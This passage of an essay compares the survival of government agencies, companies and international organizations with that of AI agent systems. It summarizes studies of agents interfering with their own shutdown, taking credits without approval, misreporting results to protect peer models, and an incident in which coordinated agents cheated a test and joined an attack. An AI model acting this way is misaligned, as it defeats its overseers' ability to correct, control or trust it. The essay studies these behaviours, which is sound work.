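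The data broadly fit this pattern, with the highest risk around the fifth year. The pattern is less clear when the risk is estimated separately for each year. The first year's risk then differs from the fifth's only at about the 10% significance level, and the risk in the 18th and 19th years looks as high as in the fifth. Still, Downs's claim implies that an agency's first year is its most dangerous, and the evidence is against that.

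Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies are less likely to be closed when the government runs a larger deficit. Their estimates imply that moving the federal budget $100 billion toward surplus raises an agency's yearly risk of closure by about half. Politicians usually say they close agencies to save money, but closing one involves severance pay, relocation and favors to legislators who would otherwise object, and most of its duties continue elsewhere.

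Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary made the same argument in 1996, when Republicans wanted to abolish her department. She told Congress that closing it would cost more at first and save little in the long run. O'Leary had a personal stake, but the pattern across hundreds of agencies suggests that her argument had some merit.

Federal programs are also commonly ended or restructured, according to *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010), which traced them after Congress passed them. Congress was most likely to change, cut or end a program when its own partisan makeup differed substantially from that of the Congress that had enacted the program. The survival of both agencies and programs therefore seems to depend largely on whether their supporters are still in power.

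Political turnover supports the explanation based on outside resources more than the others, because a new administration changes who controls an agency's money but doesn't suddenly change officials' careers or their belief in the work. Turnover is weak evidence of how hard officials try to keep an agency open, since those at a doomed agency may try harder than those at a safe one.

### Companies

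Kaufman found that the agencies he studied died at a lower rate than businesses failed. Later data on companies show that this comparison depends heavily on the definition of death.

In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales to the database they used. They found a half-life of about ten years, so about half of any group of companies would be gone a decade later. Their first estimate was seven years, but it left out companies still alive at the end of the period.

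Only 8% of the companies that disappeared had gone bankrupt or been liquidated. Another 45% had merged or been bought, and 15% had stopped listing their shares. Listed companies disappear at roughly 6% a year when all these exits are counted, faster than Lewis's agencies, but at about 0.5% a year if only bankruptcies and liquidations count. Many of the mergers would have suited the people in charge, as San/Bar's suited the family that ran it.

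The half-life was about the same whatever a company's age, so a company listed for 40 years was about as likely to disappear in the next decade as one listed for five. This is some evidence against the idea that selection fills the economy with organizations that are good at protecting themselves, because the average risk would then fall with age. But the researchers also found signs that more companies reach great ages than a constant risk predicts, so some selection of this kind may occur.

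The evidence on agencies fits selection better, because their risk of ending does seem to fall after the first several years. But it would also fall if agencies gained supporters as they aged, which was Downs's explanation, or if politicians learned which ones to keep.

### International organizations

*Governance Abhors a Vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) cites a standard dataset in which 200 of the 534 international organizations created since 1815 (37%) have ended, even though many governments must usually agree before one can close. Those 200 lasted about 23 years on average, and nearly half of them merged with another organization or handed their work to a successor.

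Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *What Kills International Organizations?* finds that external shocks are a leading factor in the deaths of international organizations. Closures were especially common around the two world wars. Organizations that do many kinds of work have lasted longer than specialized ones, perhaps because they can turn to other work when one task ends, as NATO did.

But some organizations that have not formally closed do very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, called these "zombies" and measured how active international economic organizations had been since 1950. About 52% were working, 38% were zombies and 10% were essentially dead. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, has a headquarters in Morocco, but its heads of state have not met since 1994.

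A zombie organization is weak evidence of a drive to survive, since it may exist only because no government has bothered to abolish it. Gray also found that organizations were more likely to stay active if their staff could make policy independently and if they attracted talented people. This is some of the best evidence here that staff affect whether an organization stays active, although talented people may also avoid an organization that is already failing.

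### Bodies with an end date

Someone usually has to decide to close an organization, so it can survive simply because nobody does. A *sunset rule* reverses this by ending the organization on a set date unless someone decides to keep it.

US federal agencies take advice from roughly a thousand committees of outside experts and representatives. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, each committee ends after two years unless the agency renews it or a law sets a different term. The rule has evidently not kept the number of committees as low as presidents wanted, because Bill Clinton in 1993 and Donald Trump in 2019 each ordered agencies to close at least a third of those that no law required.

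The rule is weak because the agency that set up the committee usually decides whether to renew it. Renewal takes some paperwork, while letting a committee lapse may offend its members. Most members have other jobs and receive little or no pay from the committee, so pay can't be the reason so many committees continue.

Under a 1977 Texas law, most state agencies close on a set date unless the legislature votes to keep them, usually for another 12 years. A commission of legislators and members of the public reviews each agency before the vote. By the commission's count, the legislature has abolished about 40 agencies and merged about 50 into others. It has kept most of the agencies reviewed, often with changes.

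An end date can also threaten bodies that almost everybody wants. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its session without passing the bill that would have extended several agencies, including the board that licenses doctors. Legislators had held up the bill during a fight over unrelated measures, so the sunset rule gave them something to bargain with as well as a way to remove unneeded bodies. The governor had to call a special session to save the agencies.

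United Nations resolutions give the organization *mandates*, instructions to do something such as hold a yearly conference or write a report, and these, by contrast, usually continue by default. In 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres had his staff review how the organization carries them out, and they found that a large majority had no provision for review or termination. Guterres said that in the previous year the UN had supported 27,000 meetings of 240 bodies and its secretariat had produced 1,100 reports, many of which few people read. An earlier review, which governments ordered in 2005, had petered out by 2008 with few results.

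Each report is a small task with a deadline, like the tasks Drexler expects AI services to do. The mandate that requires the reports has no end date, so they keep coming due whether or not the staff who write them want the work to continue.

Lewis's figures suggest that end dates help close agencies. US agencies founded as temporary were far more likely than others to end in any given year. For example, Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation in 1989 to sell the assets of failed savings and loans, and it closed at the end of 1995. But founders tend to choose an end date when the job is likely to end, so the date may be only part of the reason these agencies close. Congress also extended the Federal Energy Administration's 1976 end date.

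### The closures of 2025

In 2025 the second Trump administration moved to close, or cut to a minimum, several bodies that Congress had established or recognized by law, without waiting for Congress to repeal those laws. They included the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the largest, with more than 10,000 staff worldwide, and the African Development Foundation, which had only a few dozen staff and made small grants to African businesses and community groups.

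| Body | Who resisted and how | What had happened by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| USAID | Security officials refused to let Elon Musk's DOGE team see restricted material. Unions, contractors and aid groups sued. | The administration canceled most programs, and the State Department took over the rest on July 1. |
| US Institute of Peace | Staff turned DOGE away at the door. Dismissed board members sued. | A judge ruled the takeover unlawful in May, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold in June. |
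| African Development Foundation | Staff refused to let DOGE in. Its president sued, and so did a grantee. | Officials returned with US marshals and took over. A judge ruled in July that the man the administration had put in charge held the post unlawfully. |
| Inter-American Foundation | Its dismissed president sued. | A judge restored her to her post in April. |

DOGE staff returned to the Institute of Peace with police in March 2025 and took control of its headquarters. The institute's employees went back to the building after the ruling in May, but most lost their jobs again in July. In December, the State Department put Trump's name on the building.

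People with jobs to lose did much of the resisting, as the self-interest account predicts. But the security officials at USAID had more to lose by refusing than by cooperating, and the administration put them on leave. They seem to have acted out of duty, which fits the mission account better. The contractors and aid groups wanted their money, and they won one of the clearest victories in March, when the Supreme Court left in place an order requiring the government to pay for work they had already done, though this did not save the agency.

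Lewis's findings fit two of these cases well. Democrats controlled the White House and both houses of Congress when the government created USAID in 1961 and the African Development Foundation in 1980, and Republicans controlled all three in 2025. In his data, this combination carries the highest risk of termination. The Institute of Peace fits less well, because Ronald Reagan, a Republican, signed the law creating it in 1984, when Republicans also controlled the Senate. Lewis left the institute out of his count because he considered it only partly a government body.

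The courts' rulings show that legal protection can slow a closure and occasionally reverse one. But a ruling that comes months later may restore an agency that has already lost its staff and grants. Moving quickly helped the people closing the agencies, partly because they controlled the buildings, the payroll and the computer accounts.

These cases also show that closure rates are a poor measure of the drive to survive, because they reflect only whether a body lasted, not how hard anyone fought to keep it. USAID's defenders fought in court for months, and the agency still closed. Many UN mandates continue although hardly anyone fights for them.

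A system of AI services could not sue or stand at a locked door by itself, so open resistance to closure would have to come from its owner, operators or users. Its operators could give it an end date, but renewal could easily become a formality, as it did with the advisory committees. A hospital department that uses a scheduling service every day will probably renew it if the decision is left to the department. A reviewer who doesn't depend on the service, like the commission in Texas, would be more likely to let it end.

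## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Human organizations are only indirect evidence of how a system of AI services would behave, because their members are people. Researchers have recently begun to test groups of AI agents directly.

Such tests could show that a group behaves differently from its members, that it seeks resources, or that it tries to keep itself going. The first result doesn't imply the other two, since a committee that makes worse decisions than any of its members might still disband when asked. The last two are easy to confuse. *Human Values Matter* (2026) describes simulated communities of agents that run factories and fight over supplies. It classifies an attack on a neighbor as self-preservation if the attacker would otherwise starve, and as power-seeking if the attacker already has enough.

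### A consultancy and a software team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of a group of agents with a single agent. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they mainly tested its Claude models. They gave the same 12 tasks to one agent and to an organization of agents that all ran on the same model, so any difference had to come from how the work was organized.

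Shen and colleagues gave ten tasks to a consultancy of AI agents that writes proposals for business clients. The agents act as managers, specialists and interns and email the colleagues on their contact lists, and one of them writes the final proposal. Each request was based on a large enforcement action by a US federal agency, so every client wanted something that a real company had allegedly pursued by unlawful means. One client was a regional bank that wanted more customers and higher profits, which the mortgage lender Countrywide had sought through discriminatory lending.

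A software team did the other two tasks. A project manager divided the work among programmers, who approved each other's code. One task was to recommend the 50 news articles that would get the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to get more views. The other was to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

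To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave the single consultant the list of roles and had it imagine their discussion before writing, and they gave the single programmer more rounds of work. Language models graded the proposals from 1 to 7 on business value and on how well they followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. The researchers call the second grade an ethics score but claim only that it measures whether a model follows its developer's rules. The software didn't need this grading because the researchers could run it and count the misinformation and the missed cases.

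With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on the seven-point ethics scale, partly because they more often refused to write a proposal, which earned a perfect ethics score. With refusals excluded, the gap was 2.27 points. For a request to increase painkiller sales, the single agents averaged 5.16 and the organizations 3.42.

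The automatic grader was itself a language model and might have favored cautious wording, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a client carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and the organizations' 0.38. The automatic grader gave 0.85 and 0.42, a gap about a quarter larger than the one people found. The raters were crowdworkers, and experts in law or ethics might have scored the proposals differently.

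### How the constraint got lost

Shen and colleagues read the agents' records and found two mechanisms behind the gap. One was the division of labor. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with a narrow job, such as a web search or a financial forecast, did the job without raising any. A manager who splits up a task has to include the wider constraints in each part, and the managers in these organizations tended to leave them out.

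In the news task, 30 of the 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines written entirely in capitals. Of the 50 teams, 37 relied on a language model alone.

A constraint can disappear this way without anyone rejecting it. Suppose a request passes from a director to a manager, then a specialist, then an intern, and each handover has a 20% chance of omitting the warning not to mislead patients. The intern always receives the sales target, because meeting it is the purpose of the work, but receives the warning only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%).

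The other mechanism affected the agents that did object. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the agent that assembled the proposal heard mostly from those who had cooperated. In the software team, reviewers were too willing to agree. One reviewer approved a programmer's plan to maximize misinformation, although the reviewer had written a more balanced program itself.

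The Chinese army got around General Xu Qinxian's refusal in the first of these ways, by replacing him, but nobody in the consultancy ordered a replacement. This weakens the hope that training AI agents to refuse would restrain an AI organization as some employees' consciences restrain a human one.

The researchers tested 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some with hierarchies and others with no ranks, and the gap did not depend strongly on the structure.

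### Newer models and other makers

The gap varies from group to group. Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, and measured how far the organization's ethics score fell below the single agent's on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

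With the newer model, the gap between single agents and teams nearly closed in two of the three settings. In the third, the news task, single agents and teams improved by the same amount, so the teams were as far behind as before. Better training of the individual model can therefore fix the group, but a developer can't know whether it has without testing the group.

The organizations' business advantage shrank along with the ethics gap. In the consultancy, the advantage fell from 0.55 to 0.06. A customer who cares only about the business result would have little reason to use an organization of the newer agents and might prefer the older model.

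Claude Sonnet 4 showed a gap about as large as that of Opus 4.1. The two OpenAI models did not, but this doesn't show that they make safer groups. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a group, so the group had little room to score lower. GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format, and its organizations were much less effective than single agents.

Other experiments in 2026 found different ways that a group can behave unlike its individual members. Großmann reports that De Marzo and colleagues showed that agents' tendency to conform can push a population toward the opposite of the opinion each agent holds by default. Bajaj and colleagues substantially changed a group's decisions by changing only the order in which the agents took turns. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and a private channel, and some of them began plotting against the goal, although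 they didn't always act on their plans. Großmann adds that none of this work establishes that the members were perfectly aligned to begin with.

Shen and colleagues did not measure survival or budgets. The consultancy's proposals made money for the client, and the agents had no budget of their own to enlarge and no closure to resist. The results support one premise of the inference from organizations to AI services, that a group of narrow members can do what a single member wouldn't. They don't support the further step that the group would try to preserve itself or enlarge its budget.

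The first mechanism could produce self-protection, though. Suppose a company runs a booking service with many copies of a model that was trained to accept being switched off. One copy is told to keep the service available 99.9% of the time, but not that the owners may want to close the service. If that copy treats a planned closure as a fault to repair, the group has dropped its willingness to be closed in the same way that the consultancy dropped its ethics. This is a guess about an untested case, and a single careful instruction might prevent the problem.

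### An organization that expects its members to fail

Dividing the work can also make a group more reliable than its members. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, argues that human institutions don't depend on everyone being trustworthy. They separate duties and make people check each other, and AI systems could do the same. His example is a program for writing documents in which three agents have different jobs:

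- The Composer writes a draft.
- The Corroborator sees the sources and checks whether they support what the draft claims.
- The Critic sees the draft but not the sources, and judges whether it is clear and well argued.

A draft has to satisfy both reviewers. The software gives the Critic no access to the sources, whereas a university can only ask a reviewer not to find out who wrote a paper.

Over 474 writing tasks, the Corroborator classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. The drafts that passed took an average of 4.3 rounds, and their quality scores rose by 79% from the first version to the last. In one case, Waites assigned a task that the agents could not do honestly with the material they had. The Composer began by making things up, but after five rounds the system declined the task and proposed alternatives without being instructed to.

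These figures are weaker evidence than the comparison by Shen and colleagues, because Waites did not run the same tasks through a single agent. A single agent that revised its own draft four times might also have improved it. The 79% covers only drafts that the reviewers accepted, and about three in ten projects were never completed. The classifications also came from the system's own reviewer, and the system wrote most of the paper about itself under Waites's direction. He calls the cases illustrative and says the idea still needs to be tested in controlled experiments.

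Even so, the two studies are compatible. The consultancy's agents could drop a colleague who objected and finish without it, whereas in Waites's system the work stops until the reviewer is satisfied. Drexler's conditions for collusion include the same distinction. The Corroborator also has a definite source to check a draft against. A reviewer judging whether a loan proposal is fair has no such source, and Shen and colleagues found that adding reviewers did not close the gap in their study.

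The same design could limit budget growth. A company could require a reviewing program to approve each request for computing time, and could give it the usage records but not the requesting program's arguments. This would address half of Niskanen's problem, since the bureau would no longer be the only side that knew the costs.

### One agent and a blocked path

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), the most careful recent study of resource-seeking and self-preservation, tested single agents. It gave ten models seven office-like jobs on a computer. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules forbade in most versions. In one job, a cloud service was about to run short of credits, and the agent could ask for more or take some from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent had to finish an analysis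 before the company shut down its machine, and could either request an extension or interfere with the shutdown.

The prompts deliberately avoided mentioning the shortcuts or threatening the agent, so the models had to find the shortcuts on their own. In earlier tests, models had often sabotaged their own shutdown, but later analysis traced much of this to ambiguous instructions.

Each model did each job three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 attempts. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Two Google Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three jobs, including the two described above, accounted for 73.

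The eight versions differed in one respect at a time, which shows what makes the behavior more likely:

| Change to the job | Change in how often agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| The official procedure can't succeed | +15.7 points |
| The rules allow the shortcut | +6.2 points |
| The rules are vague | +4.8 points |
| The job is described as critical | None |
| The shortcut is allowed but no longer helps | −7.6 points, compared with allowed and useful |

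Agents broke the rules in 4 of 210 attempts when the official procedure worked. When it was blocked, they broke them in 37 of 210 (about 18%), but most agents left the job unfinished instead. One model covered a 500-credit shortfall by taking exactly 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and stopped.

This fits Bostrom's account of instrumental reasons better than the idea of an urge. The agents took more shortcuts when these helped with the job, and calling the job critical made no difference. The agent with the 72-hour migration had a reason to protect itself only because an interruption would ruin the job. This experiment found real agents acting on similar reasons some of the time. The model that took 500 credits also took no more than the job needed, whereas Niskanen's official would have taken more.

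In 74 of the 83 shortcut cases that the records clearly supported, the agent had tried the official procedure first. In a small follow-up that repeated the blocked version with the two Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts. This fell to 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck, and reminding them of the rules worked equally well. Operators can therefore remove much of the incentive to take the shortcut by giving agents an acceptable way to report failure.

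Behavior of this kind doesn't show that an agent has a lasting goal. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) makes this point about a test that scores models' written answers for signs of reasoning about evading shutdown or copying themselves. A high score doesn't establish that the model has such a goal or would behave the same way in another context. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues likewise found no direct evidence that their agents were planning strategically against the people they worked for.

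They also point out that their jobs were short and involved no coordination between agents. The experiment did not directly test whether a group would take the shortcut more often than its members. Shen and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that it would, because an agent whose only task is to cover the shortfall may never have seen the finance rules.

### Groups that run short of resources

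Little research has examined whether groups of AI agents seek resources. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) observed in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* that researchers had discussed power-seeking in single agents but had hardly explored it in multi-agent systems. Researchers have since begun to study it in simulations, but most of these involve agents that compete with each other.

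In *The Energy Society* (2026), every word an agent produces uses up part of a fixed allowance, much as a company pays for computing time, and an agent that exhausts its allowance stops operating. When the agents competed, they sometimes used their recommendations about each other to benefit themselves. The paper calls continued operation "survival" only by analogy, since a program that stops doesn't die as a living thing does.

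*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) tested agents on a grid where they search for energy and disappear when they run out. Moving uses two units of energy and staying put uses one. The researchers gave the agents no goal of surviving and told them only about their surroundings and available actions. Several models still attacked other agents when energy was scarce. But the setup closely resembles a familiar kind of computer game, and a language model trained on human writing would have learned how people play such games. The attacks could therefore be imitation of human players, which is Drexler's mimicry channel, without any drive of the model's own.

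These simulations also measure how individual agents behave, but a comparison with a government bureau requires measuring how the group behaves. Suppose ten agents have 1,000 units each, and one takes 300 from a neighbor. The group still has 10,000 units. A group that behaved like a growing bureau would ask its operators for a total of 11,000, and neither simulation was built to test that.

### Models that protect each other

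There is more evidence of self-preservation, though most of it also comes from testing one model at a time. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Yujin Potter and colleagues (2026) gave a model a task that could lead to another model being shut down, such as grading its work. They described the two models' past dealings but never asked the first model to protect the second. All eight leading models they tested protected the other model at least some of the time, for instance by misreporting results or interfering with the shutdown. They protected cooperative peers more often than uncooperative ones, and in one condition the rate reached 99%. The models also did more to preserve themselves when a peer was present.

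This matters for the inference from organizations because a group could be hard to close even if no member had a personal stake or defended itself, as long as the members defended each other. Loyalty among colleagues works similarly in human organizations, and it helped to keep the Woman's Christian Temperance Union going.

The researchers don't know the cause. They suggested to Fortune (2026) that the models may have learned from human writing to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or something like solidarity among AI systems. Solidarity now looks less likely, because in later tests several models protected a human employee facing dismissal about as much as they protected an AI peer. Many people would want an assistant to be reluctant to cause harm, but that reluctance is a drawback when the assistant's job is to decide what to close.

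Such a reviewer could keep a service running past its end date. Suppose a hospital asks a model to review its scheduling service every year, and the service has become bad enough to close. If the model wrongly passes it half the time, the service lasts one extra year on average. If the model passes it 90% of the time, the service lasts nine extra years on average. The Texas legislature relies on reviewers who don't depend on the agency under review. These experiments suggest that this kind of independence, which a model from a different company might have, may not be enough, and that the hospital should also test the reviewer on services that clearly ought to fail.

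The peer in these experiments was mostly a name and a record of past work. It couldn't ask for help or give any in return, so the experiments show how one agent treats another but not how a working group would respond to its own closure.

### Agents that organized themselves

In the largest case so far, an accident in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately began to coordinate without instructions while taking a security test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it, and were also inclined to help their peers. Some agents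 risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

This is the best evidence that a group of AI agents can develop aims that nobody assigned, and pursue them on a scale that no member could manage alone. It fits the mission account better than self-interest, since some members gave up their own chance of success. But the group wanted information to pass a test, and neither of the motives in the report is a wish to keep running. Activity fell sharply once many of the agents' runs had ended. The agents' limited tasks also did not stop them from seeking access and influence well beyond those limits, which is a warning for Drexler's argument.

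This interpretation of the agents' motives is provisional. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the three investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to search the records, because people could not have read them all in the time available. The investigators noticed no cases of the model lying in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught any.

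The group was also far larger than any in the experiments. Shen and colleagues used at most 16 agents in a consultancy. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) treats group size as something that can itself change a group's behavior, so results from small groups may not apply to large ones.

### An experiment that is still missing

None of these studies compares how a single agent and an organization of agents respond to the closure of their own service. Researchers could make this comparison by combining two of the existing designs. They could give a single agent and an organization built on the same model the same service to run, ask each for next year's budget, and then announce that the service will close in a month. The measures would be how much each requests beyond what the work needs and how many of the closure steps it leaves undone.

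If the single agent closed the service on time and the organization didn't, members with narrow roles would have produced self-preservation without any personal stake, as the inference from organizations predicts. If both resisted equally, the cause would more likely lie in the model or its instructions than in the organization. The researchers would also need a version in which the announcement concerns somebody else's service, because a model that tends to resist closing any service would otherwise appear to be defending itself.
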